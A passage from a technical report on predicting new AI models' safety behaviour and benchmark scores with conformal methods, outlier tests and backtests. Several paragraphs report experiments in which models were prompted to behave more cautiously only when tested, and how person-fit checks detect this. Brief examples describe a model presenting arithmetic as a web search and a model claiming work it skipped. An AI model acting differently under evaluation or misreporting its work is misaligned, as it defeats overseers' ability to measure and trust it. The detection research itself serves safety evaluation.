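The actual loss can be much smaller, because an error in the ratio matters only if it changes the distribution of prediction errors. In a simulation with five traits and 2,000 calibration points, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found that a flexible estimate of the ratio was wrong by a total variation distance of 0.19, but this shifted the distribution of prediction errors by only 0.003. The estimate was still unusable for a guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set in hand, because its largest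 weight, 36, required a safety margin of 20 percentage points when the target allowed only 10% of outcomes to be missed. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) develops more precise theory for estimated weights, but only for parametric ratios, which are described by a formula with a fixed set of unknown numbers.

Large weights can make the bound unstable even when the two populations are mostly alike. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which a small fraction of new cases falls in a tiny region that earlier data rarely reach. The populations are close overall, but the density ratio in that region is so large that a few calibration points can change the bound substantially. Wang and Goel cap the weights at some value *B* while estimating them, and raise the target coverage to make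 up for the resulting bias, which they can estimate from the data.

Capping suits small shifts better than generational jumps. For the jump from a mean of 0 to a mean of 2, a cap of 10 creates a bias of 28 percentage points, so a developer who wants 90% coverage would have to aim for 118%. A cap of 50 reduces the bias to 9 points, but that cap is far above the largest calibration weight of 3.6 and would affect only new models scoring above about 3.

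A developer with few earlier models could also avoid setting any aside for calibration. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) refits the predictor once for each earlier model, leaving that model out, and weights the resulting errors by the density ratio. Every model is then used for both fitting and calibration, but the guaranteed coverage drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. If the developer in the example had 38 earlier models with the same spread of scores, the highest guaranteed coverage with a finite bound for a new model at 1 would be about 90%, the same as when half of them are set aside, but the predictor would be fitted to 37 models instead of 19.

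### Why weights cannot repair a conditional shift

The derivation depends on *f*(*y*|*x*) being the same for both generations, so that it cancels. If the new generation has a different density *g*(*y*|*x*), the correct weight becomes

*w*(*x*) · *g*(*y*|*x*)/*f*(*y*|*x*).

To calculate the extra factor, the developer would need to know how new models with given traits behave, which is what the forecast is supposed to estimate.

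Suppose a new training method doubles the rate of risky behaviour at every level of capability, and the developer has plenty of earlier models with exactly the new model's traits. Perfect weights would select those models, but the prediction errors for those models come from before the change. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a 95% bound then covers the new model only 74% of the time. The developer's data before release would be the same whether or not the new method had this effect, so any bound calculated from those data would also be the same.

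In *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) derive an upper limit on the shortfall in coverage that remains after reweighting. The limit is the gap, at the chosen error bound, between the cumulative distribution of the weighted calibration errors and that of the new errors. They reduced such gaps in traffic and epidemic forecasts by building known physical mechanisms into the predictor, because relationships based on mechanisms are more likely to hold in a new setting. Developers have no comparable equations for how a language model's traits lead to misbehaviour.

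Even if the relation is stable, a developer who knows neither the relation nor the density ratio cannot get a useful guarantee from a finite number of models. Yang and colleagues proved that, when the outcome can be any real number, a method with guaranteed coverage under every possible covariate shift must produce prediction sets of infinite expected size. This is because such a method could also be used to test whether group and outcome are related once the traits are known, and earlier work had shown that no such test can be both valid and informative without further assumptions. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proved a similar result for guarantees that hold with high confidence for a given data set.

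Both groups accepted guarantees that become accurate only as the data grow. Yang and colleagues' method estimates the density ratio and the distribution of errors for given traits. Its bias depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so one estimate can be fairly poor if the other is very good. With nineteen earlier models and a few new ones, both estimates are likely to be poor.

### Adapting without overlap

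Weighting also requires every kind of model in the new generation to have had some chance of appearing among the earlier ones. The example meets this requirement in theory, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every score, but about 64% of the next generation would be more capable than the best calibration model.

The covariate shift assumption does not restrict the outcomes of new cases that lie outside the earlier data. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses this fact in an impossibility proof. A method that succeeds in one possible future fails in another that looks identical beforehand. For a model more capable than all its predecessors, a rate of 0.01% and a rate of 10% would both satisfy the assumption.

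Researchers have asked whether weaker kinds of similarity might be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examined which assumptions a learner needs when it has outcomes from one population and must predict them in another. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, covariate shift is insufficient unless the trait distributions are also close and a single predictor would work well in both populations. If either condition is missing, the learner's error rate can exceed one half with a probability of more than one half. Closeness in these theorems means that a chosen class of predictors can hardly tell the populations apart. It neither implies overlap nor follows from it. The two bell curves in the example overlap everywhere, yet a simple cut-off at a capability score of 1 puts 84% of each generation on the correct side.

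Redefining the traits can create overlap, but it can also make the covariate-shift assumption implausible. If a developer scores each model relative to its own generation, the best models of 2024 and 2026 both get +1. The generations then match perfectly, but the assumption now requires those two models to misbehave at similar rates, which nobody has reason to believe. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out more generally that covariate shift can hold for the original traits and fail for transformed ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that making two populations look similar cannot supply outcomes where the earlier data have none.

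Using more traits makes the covariate-shift assumption more believable but makes overlap less likely. If capability is the only trait, a change in refusal strictness between generations would violate the assumption. Measuring refusal strictness as well removes that problem. But if half of nineteen earlier models resemble the new one on any given trait, and the traits are unrelated, only two or three will resemble it on three traits at once, and probably none on six.

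### Allowing the relation to drift

*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) allows the relation between traits and outcomes to change, as long as the ranking of traits by how likely they make the outcome stays the same. The method predicts categories, so a developer might use it to predict whether a model's failure rate will be above 0.1%. Let η(*x*) be the probability that an earlier model with traits *x* has a failure rate above 0.1%, and η′(*x*) the probability for a new model with the same traits. Posterior drift means that η(*x*) = φ(η′(*x*)) for some strictly increasing function φ.

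For example, suppose 10% of strict earlier models and 30% of lenient ones exceeded the threshold. If the figures for the new generation are 40% and 60%, the assumption can still hold, because lenient models remain the riskier group, but it fails if they are 60% and 40%. When the assumption holds, the developer can learn from earlier models how to rank new ones by risk, and needs data from the new generation mainly to set the cut-off in that ranking.

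That still requires new-generation models with known outcomes, and density ratios within each category. Wang and Qiao's guarantee applies to each category separately, so by the usual counting argument, a useful 95% guarantee for models above the threshold needs at least 19 calibration models that exceeded it. A release series could supply a few outcomes from the new generation, for instance if a company releases a small model some months before a larger one, but it is unlikely to supply dozens. Few developers will have 19 models that failed in the relevant way.

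The order may not be stable either. In the simulated hacking exercises, for example, the attack rate of Anthropic's models peaked with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. If more capable models attacked more often before Mythos 5 and less often after it, a ranking learned from the earlier models would put the later ones in the wrong order.

### When earlier results shape the next model

Developers look at how their current models behave before deciding how to train the next one, so the new model's traits depend on the earlier models' results. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction assumes that the two are independent.

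Protein designers have the same problem when they measure some proteins, train a predictor on the results, and use it to choose a new protein that should do better than any of them. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its method weights each data point by how likely the design procedure would have been to choose it after seeing all the other data. The resulting intervals have guaranteed coverage with any number of data points, even though the designers used the predictor to choose the new protein.

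The method requires that the analyst know the selection rule well enough to calculate or simulate its probabilities, that the relation between traits and outcome stay fixed, and that the rule select only from regions the earlier data could have covered. In the main experiments, the rule picked each protein with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted quality), so larger values of λ favoured the top predictions more strongly. The relation was fixed because a given protein sequence glows equally brightly however it was chosen.

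AI development meets these conditions much less well. No formula gives the probability that a company, after seeing one set of safety results, will produce a model with particular traits. A developer could come closer by training many candidate versions and choosing among them with a randomised rule written down in advance. A rule that always picks the best candidate wouldn't work, because it would give the others no chance of selection and leave the earlier models with almost no weight. The relation between test results and real use is even harder to keep fixed, because a company may change it by training against a measured behaviour.

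This feedback recurs many times over a series of releases. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proved that a valid conformal method exists for essentially any joint distribution of the data, even if the data are not exchangeable. However, the analyst has to know that distribution and, in the general case, evaluate it for every ordering of the data, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for nineteen earlier models and a new one.

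For repeated feedback with a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes, Prinster and colleagues simplified the calculation by using only the most recent selection steps. In simulated protein design with a neural network predictor, versions that used the last three or four steps kept their target coverage through all ten rounds, but some of their intervals were infinite because the selection rule had moved too far from the earlier data. Methods that ignored the feedback or allowed for only one step of it fell below the target.

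They could keep the intervals finite by limiting how far the rule moved in each round. A developer could similarly make smaller changes between releases, so that each new model has close predecessors with known behaviour. That would improve overlap and let the developer measure any change in how traits relate to behaviour before the next change was made.

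## Detecting that a new model lies outside the population

Reweighting fails when no earlier model resembles the new one, and it cannot correct for a change that the measured traits do not reflect. A developer can look for warning signs at several stages. Before testing, they can compare the new model's training and tools with those of earlier models. After some testing, they can check whether the model's traits lie within the span of the population and whether its individual answers fit those traits. Once they have transcripts of the model at work, they can search them for behaviour nobody has seen before.

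An alarm at any stage means the predictor's past errors may be a poor guide to its errors on the new model. It doesn't mean the model is dangerous, since a model that is much safer than its predecessors can also set off an alarm.

### Training, tools and deployment

The earliest check is to list what has changed since the last model in the population. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is a useful starting point because it requires a developer who wants to treat a new model as similarly safe to a reference model to consider differences in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safety mitigations and affordances. Affordances include the tools, computing power and physical systems that the model can use. The code groups them with other features of the model's setting, such as how closely people oversee the model.

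The developer also needs to know the reference model well. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it requires the developer to have access to everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Outside analysts rarely have that access, so they may miss an important difference in training.

Almost every frontier model has some new feature, so a rule that flagged any change would flag almost every release. Past releases give some guidance on which changes matter. If the predictor's errors stayed small when several earlier models gained new tools, one more tool of the same kind is a fairly minor concern. If the new model can work unsupervised for hours and no calibration model could, the past errors provide no evidence about how that ability affects the predictor's accuracy.

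### Position in trait space

Checking one trait at a time misses unusual combinations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a model is from the population average, taking into account how much each trait varies and how the traits are correlated:

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Here *x* contains the new model's traits, μ contains the population averages, and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. For two standardised traits *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, this becomes

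*D*² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose capability and refusal strictness have a correlation of 0.9 among earlier models, so stronger models nearly always refuse more. A model at (+1.5, +1.5) is strong and strict, as expected, and its distance is about 1.5, while an equally strong but lenient model at (+1.5, −1.5) has a distance of about 6.7. Neither of the lenient model's scores is unusual alone, because about one model in 15 scores above +1.5 on a given trait and as many score below −1.5. If the traits follow a normal distribution, 31% of models lie farther out than the strict model, but fewer than one in a billion lie farther out than the lenient one.

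These figures assume that the developer knows the correlation exactly. If they estimated it from nineteen models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.96, and the lenient model's distance could be from 4.3 to 10.7. That model would still be a clear outlier, but a less extreme one might or might not count as an outlier.

Adding traits makes the estimates much worse. With two traits and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cutoff is a distance of 2.4 if the developer knows the population's averages and covariances, and 2.8 if they estimate them from nineteen models. With ten traits, the cutoffs are 4.3 and 8.1. With nineteen traits or more, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the developer can't calculate the distance.

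Irrelevant traits can also hide a real difference. Suppose a new model is three standard deviations from the average on one trait. A test of that trait alone would flag it at the 5% level. If the developer adds nine unrelated traits on which the model is ordinary, a test of the combined distance at the same level flags it only about 41% of the time, even if the developer knows the population exactly.

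In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image recognition. They measured how often an unfamiliar image received a larger Mahalanobis distance than a familiar one. Keeping only the most relevant features raised this rate by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so nobody could have chosen the right features in advance.

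A developer can also compare models without naming any traits. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) describes a method that gives every model the same questions, measures how much each pair's answers differ, and places similar models close together on a map. A new model's distance from earlier ones may indicate how reliable a prediction about it is. The map shows only differences that appear in answers to the chosen questions, and making it accurate may take many costly responses from each model.

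### Conformal p-values

Turning a distance into a false-alarm rate usually requires an assumption about the distribution of the traits. A conformal p-value instead compares the new model's distance with those of the *n* calibration models:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration models at least as far out)/(*n* + 1).

If the new model is exchangeable with the others, the chance that *p* is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%. This is the same kind of test that Tibshirani and colleagues use to explain conformal prediction, applied here to distances.

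With nineteen calibration models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. In the nineteen-model example, new models with capability scores of 2.5 and 10 both get this p-value. Testing at the 1% level requires at least 99 calibration models, as with conformal bounds.

The developer has to treat all twenty models alike. If they estimate the averages and covariances from only the nineteen calibration models, those models' distances will be too small relative to the new model's. With ten traits, an ordinary new model's squared distance would average almost three times that of the calibration models. The developer can avoid this by estimating the averages and covariances from a separate set of models, or from all twenty together.

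Like coverage, the false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that a guarantee on this average may be too weak for someone who tests many new cases against a single calibration set.

Unusual models already in the population make new ones harder to detect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that the test becomes conservative when the reference data contain outliers with large scores. If one of the nineteen calibration models was a failed experiment with an extreme distance, a new model with a slightly smaller distance can't get a p-value below 0.10. Removing the failed experiment would make the test more sensitive, but the population would no longer include the full range of models the developer produces.

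### Evidence from successive releases

A single p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, but several in a row would be hard to dismiss. Conformal test martingales combine the evidence from successive releases by treating it as a series of bets against exchangeability. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each release multiplies it by an amount that depends on the new p-value and averages 1 if the models are exchangeable. If they are, the chance that the capital ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, so an alarm set at 100, an example in *Retrain or not retrain* by Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

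To monitor prediction errors, the developer ranks each new error among all those so far. The p-value for the *n*-th model is

*p* = (number of earlier models with larger errors + *u*)/*n*,

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes the p-values exactly uniform under exchangeability. The gambler can use earlier p-values to choose the next bet, but not the underlying data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale based on the full data would have to stay constant, so it could never accumulate evidence.

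One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − *p*, so the capital grows when new errors are unusually large. Since no release can increase the capital by more than half, reaching 100 takes at least 12 releases. Vovk and colleagues divide the starting capital equally between a bet on large errors, a bet on small errors and no bet, which raises the minimum to 15.

A permanent change can take longer to detect, because models released after it are compared partly with each other. Suppose every model after the nineteenth has a larger error than the first nineteen. The twentieth model has the largest error so far, but the thirtieth typically ranks in the middle of the newer models. If the capital is 1 when the change happens, the simple bet takes about 16 releases to reach 100.

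Bolder bets can raise an alarm faster. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) simulates a bet that multiplies the capital by 0.15*p*^(−0.85). When *p* is 0.025, the capital grows about 3.5 times, so four such releases in a row are enough for an alarm. But when *p* is 0.5, the gambler loses 73% of the capital.

Losses during a long stable period make a later change harder to detect, because the gambler must first win them back. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the number of observations before the change. They avoid this by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the results, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one simulation with a late change, the restarted version detected the change about 350 times faster.

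Even the faster methods usually need more releases than a developer has. Vovk and colleagues ran their martingales on data about 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With the alarm set to go off when a martingale reached 100, the median delay was 29 red wines for a score based on distance from earlier data, and between 55 and 720 for scores based on prediction errors. The distance score doesn't use outcomes, so a developer could use a similar one before release. But it would also raise an alarm when the traits change and the predictor stays accurate.

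*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends using martingales to detect change over time, alongside tests for single outliers. Martingales suit a steady stream of results from one deployed model better than a few model releases a year.

### Fit of the response pattern

Two models can have the same trait score but give safe answers to very different questions. Person-fit statistics, which psychologists use to detect cheating and careless answers in examinations, measure how improbable a pattern of answers is given the estimated trait. The popular statistic *lz* starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

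ℓ = Σ [*X*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ + (1 − *X*ᵢ) log(1 − *P*ᵢ)],

where *X*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers item *i* safely and 0 if it does not, and *P*ᵢ is the probability of a safe answer according to item response theory. The analyst subtracts the expected value of ℓ and divides by its standard deviation. Strongly negative values indicate an improbable pattern.

Suppose a test has ten equally discriminating items, and models with a certain trait score have a 90% chance of answering each of five easy items safely and a 10% chance for each of five hard ones. A model that answers only the five easy items safely has an *lz* of 1.1. A model that answers three easy and two hard items safely has the same total and estimated trait score, but its *lz* is −3.2.

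Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains that *lz* varies less than a standard normal distribution because the analyst has to estimate the trait from the same answers. The usual cutoffs, such as −1.28 for the lowest 10% of ordinary models, therefore miss too many unusual patterns. Sinharay derives a corrected formula, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took their cutoff from real models. On a subset of HarmBench, the lowest 10% of 171 models had values of −0.87 or less.

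They then prompted models to behave more cautiously under test, to see whether an auditor could detect it. One version applied the extra caution to every item, another only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and a third only when a particular cue appeared. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in the weakest category and 97% of the runs where a cue triggered it. It flagged only 35% of the runs with extra caution on every item, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks much like an ordinary strict model.

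The ability-shift check is better at detecting uniform caution. It re-estimates the model's trait from 40 items and flags any shift from the earlier estimate that is too large to be chance in such a short test. Uniform caution shifted the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. The check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and combining it with person-fit caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind. The combination's false-alarm rate must be at least 10%, because an ordinary model can fail either test.

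The experiment had only 30 or 31 runs of each kind. The 90% figure comes from 28 of 31 runs, so its 95% interval is about 74% to 98% even if the runs are independent. More importantly, these were prompted models, and a model that learned during training to behave differently when tested might be harder to catch. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether the methods would detect a model trained to evade them.

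Person-fit statistics can also wrongly flag weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a similar statistic to language models' answers on medical benchmarks and found improbable patterns disproportionately often among low-ability models. The main cause was sensitivity to question format. A developer can reduce these false alarms by basing the cutoff on models similar in ability to the new one.

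A more basic limitation of the ability-shift check is that a new model has no earlier estimate to compare against. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't solve this, because the difference may reflect better training. The developer can still compare an early version of the new model with the final one, or a single version under two system prompts.

Response fingerprints also require a record of the same model, because the auditor compares the model's answers to individual items with its earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item test could separate 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models by their trait on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs had similar traits but still differed on a median of 1,052 items. When they collected new answers from 16 online services, fingerprints identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind those services.

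Fingerprints are most useful after release, when a company may change the model behind a service without changing its name. Before concluding that a model has changed, an auditor should measure how much its answers ordinarily vary on the same items with the same scoring. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. But the median service differed on 25% of the items between repeated collections, because the automated scoring was sensitive to small changes in wording. On Do-Not-Answer, which used a more stable scoring method, the median was 2.8%.

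### Searching transcripts for new behaviour

The checks on traits and answers require someone to decide beforehand what to measure. Searching transcripts can find behaviour that nobody had thought of, such as "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used a web tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a search.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two automated searches for differences in behaviour between two models. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, which come from real conversations and were not chosen to test any particular behaviour. One search uses a language model to group and summarise the differences between their answers. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable features, to find features that appear more often in one model's answers. Both produce claims such as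 "model A does this more often than model B", and the simpler language-model method is competitive with the sparse autoencoder.

Researchers can also compare the models' internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for models with different designs and recommends the method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which researchers must then validate in other ways.

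Automated searches often report false patterns, so their results need validation. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several searches based on language models and found that, on average, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

They reduced this by using half of the queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them. Each test produces an e-value, which measures the winnings from betting that the pattern is real, like the capital in a martingale. The method reports the largest group of *k* patterns whose e-values are all at least *K*/(α*k*), where *K* is the maximum number of patterns the search can propose and α is the target share of false discoveries. With *K* = 10 and a target of 10%, reporting one pattern requires an e-value of at least 100, while reporting five requires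 at least 20 for each.

This brought the share of false discoveries down to about the 10% target but cut the number of true ones by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, found more true patterns under the same guarantee, partly because it does not require fixing the number of patterns in advance.

Rare behaviour may not appear in the transcripts. If a model does something in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example. When a search finds unfamiliar behaviour, the developer has to search earlier models' transcripts just as thoroughly before calling it new.

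### Differences that nobody measured

The main limitation is that a new model may differ from earlier ones in a trait that nobody measured. For example, if it differs only in how often it claims to have done work it skipped, and the developer didn't measure that, its distance on the measured traits will be small, however many earlier models the developer has.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. A dog picture received a larger distance than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Training did not require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two were nearly the same.

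Measurements inside a language model can have the same weakness. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tried to detect weakened safety training by measuring how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The method classified 10 of 14 models correctly in cross-validation. One modified model had a separation of 5.45 standard deviations, above the pass mark of 3.5, but complied with 97% of harmful test requests. The modification had left the separation intact and changed the model's behaviour by altering something the method did not measure.

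An alarm is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model differs from the population in a way that would spoil the prediction. The check has a 10% false-alarm rate and catches 35% of such models, the rate person-fit achieved for uniform caution. An alarm raises the probability from 20% to 47%, but no alarm lowers it only to 15%. If the model differs on an unmeasured trait, the check may flag it no more often than an ordinary model, in which case neither result changes the 20%.

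Adding checks helps if they respond to different kinds of change, but it also produces more false alarms. Four independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will together flag about 19% of ordinary models. Developers can estimate how often the checks catch a particular kind of change by testing them on models altered in known ways, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, but the estimate may not apply to untested kinds of change.

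## Testing benchmark-score predictors on later releases

A developer can test how well a predictor works on new models by applying it to past releases whose results are already known. In a backtest, the developer gives the predictor data only from models released before the one being predicted. Most published backtests involve benchmark scores, which are public and cover dozens of models.

### How to run a backtest

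1. Choose a date and discard everything that was unavailable then. This includes later models, later scores for earlier models, and benchmarks that nobody had written yet.
2. Fit the predictor to what remains, including any settings that need tuning.
3. Predict the next release and record the prediction.
4. Compare it with the actual result.
5. Move the date past that release and repeat.

The average error means little without something to compare it with. A good comparison is the simple rule that a new model gets the same score as its predecessor from the same company. A predictor that misses by 4 points on average is useful if this rule misses by 12, but if the rule misses by 3, the predictor is less accurate than assuming no change.

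Information from the future can leak into a backtest unnoticed, especially when the predictor is a language model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to estimate hidden benchmark scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it used anonymous labels. General knowledge about the benchmarks may explain some of the difference, but GPT-5.5 may also have memorised scores from public leaderboards.

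### Why a random split flatters a predictor

Many studies choose their test models at random. The predictor then learns from models released after the test model as well as before it, which makes the task easier.

Suppose each new model's score equals the previous model's score plus a fixed rise *d* and a random change with variance *s*². Predicting that a model will match the previous model's score gives an expected squared error of *d*² + *s*². Someone who also knows the following model's score can average the scores before and after, which cancels the fixed rise and reduces the expected squared error to *s*²/2. If *d* is 4 points and *s* is 3, the typical error is 5 points for repeating the previous score and 2.1 points for averaging. A forecaster who knew *d* exactly but not the later score would still have a typical error of 3 points.

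A random split can also leave the most important step of a forecast untested. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by applying the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmark scores instead of single answers. They then related a model's capability on this scale, *C*, to its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people:

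time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship to a random 60% of the models with known time horizons and used the other 40% to check it. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85. The capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year. They extended this trend by three years, to *C* = 4.4 in October 2028, which corresponds to a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

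The most capable model in their data, GPT-5, had a *C* of 2.65, so the random check provides no evidence that the relationship holds at 4.4. The relationship is also exponential, so an error of 0.2 in *C* changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of two. The ten best models in the data all had *C* values within about 0.2 of each other.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos backtested their own predictor, BenchPress, on real releases. It fills the gaps in the table of public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which had 2,604 known scores in May 2026, or 23.3% of the total. After converting percentages to the logit scale and standardising each benchmark, BenchPress predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

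μ + *a*ₘ + *c*_b + *u*ₘ · *v*_b.

Here μ is the overall average, *a*ₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and *c*_b is the same quantity for the benchmark. The vectors *u*ₘ and *v*_b each contain two numbers, and their product corrects for models that are unusually good or bad at particular kinds of benchmark.

The researchers chose two factors because that number predicted hidden scores best. In the completed table, the first factor tracked general capability, and the second separated long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in parts of the table without gaps. However, those parts were as small as six models by 13 benchmarks, and two factors explain a fair share of the variance in tables that small even when the numbers are random.

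The backtest covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, which numbered between 23 and 59. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

| Scores revealed from the new model | Median error (points) | Range across the 27 models |
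|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 4.3–14.1 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 2.9–7.5 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 0.5–5.7 |

Scores from the new model helped much more than additional earlier models did. With five scores revealed, the median error was 5.0 points for the first nine releases and 4.7 for the last nine, although the number of earlier models had grown from around 30 to more than 50.

The reported errors with five and ten scores revealed are too low, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors were automatically zero, so its reported median error of 0.5 points was the smallest of the other eleven. For a model with 34 known scores, the middle of the range, the reported median with ten revealed is roughly the 30th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress predicted. If those errors follow a bell curve,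 their median was about 6 points with five scores revealed and 4.5 points with ten.

The backtest also did not fully limit its data to what was available before the new model's release. Its cut-off applied only to models, so an earlier model's row could contain scores published after that release. The reported counts of earlier models also imply that the data for predicting GPT-5 included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released on the same day.

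Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not compare the backtest errors with the errors from predicting that each new model will score the same as the company's previous one. That prediction might do quite well when a company releases models every few months. In a test on randomly hidden scores, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. But a benchmark's average is a much weaker baseline than the previous model's score.

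The backtest also excludes about 24 of the 84 models, those released on or after the day GPT-5.1 came out, so it provides no evidence about the newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers left them out because BenchPress would have predicted them from almost the whole table, which they did not consider a meaningful historical test. But a developer predicting its next model would also use all the data available. The researchers chose the period before looking at the errors, so they did not pick it to flatter the results.

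### What made models easier to predict

BenchPress predicted scores more accurately when the table contained models similar to the new one. Its predictions were significantly worse without the models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the new model's. Removing all models from the new model's developer had no clear effect, so a similar pattern of scores seems to matter more than a shared developer.

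Zeng and Papailiopoulos split the models into three groups by release date and predicted the newest group's scores after revealing three from each model. Predictions based on the middle group were significantly more accurate than those based on the oldest. A developer who stops testing its recent models on the old benchmarks would lose this advantage.

When scores were hidden at random across all 84 models, the error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest. In the backtest with five scores revealed, the largest error was only 2.6 times the smallest, probably because the 27 models were all recent and well documented. Weaker models and models without built-in reasoning were generally harder to predict.

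Prediction error also varies by benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a similar method to tests of AI agents, with half the scores hidden at random. The typical error was about 6 points, but it reached 22 points on ResearchCodeBench and 20 on FinanceAgent. Predictions can therefore be very poor for the benchmark a developer cares about, even when the average error across many benchmarks is much smaller.

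### Intervals tested on missing scores

BenchPress also gives conformal prediction intervals. A small neural network estimates how unreliable each prediction is from how much several predictors disagree and how much related data the table contains. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divide past errors by these estimates, find the 90th percentile of the ratios, and multiply it by the estimate for the new prediction. The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 60 could easily score 50 or 70.

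They built and evaluated these intervals using randomly hidden scores, not new models. Every test model had other scores in the table and contributed errors to the calibration data. In a separate check of 80% intervals, they hid ten scores on each of 23 well-covered benchmarks, and the intervals contained the true score 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the intervals are reliable for filling in missing scores of known models.

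Predicting a new model's scores is a different problem because the errors may all be in the same direction. If BenchPress overestimates the model's general capability, it will overestimate many of its scores. The calibration data contain thousands of prediction errors, but these come from only 84 models, and the number of models limits what a conformal interval can guarantee for a new one.

A developer could calibrate on backtest errors instead, with one error per release for each benchmark. A 95% upper bound would need at least 19 past releases with a score on that benchmark. Three quarters of the table is empty, so few benchmarks would have that many.

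### When the new model is better than all the others

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result than the BenchPress backtest. It compares 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. Ten of them also use other models' answers to all the questions, while the eleventh just averages the new model's results on 50 random questions.

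They ran each method on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. In one test, they split the models at random. In the other, they trained the methods on the weakest half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The table shows the average error in points for four of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
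|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
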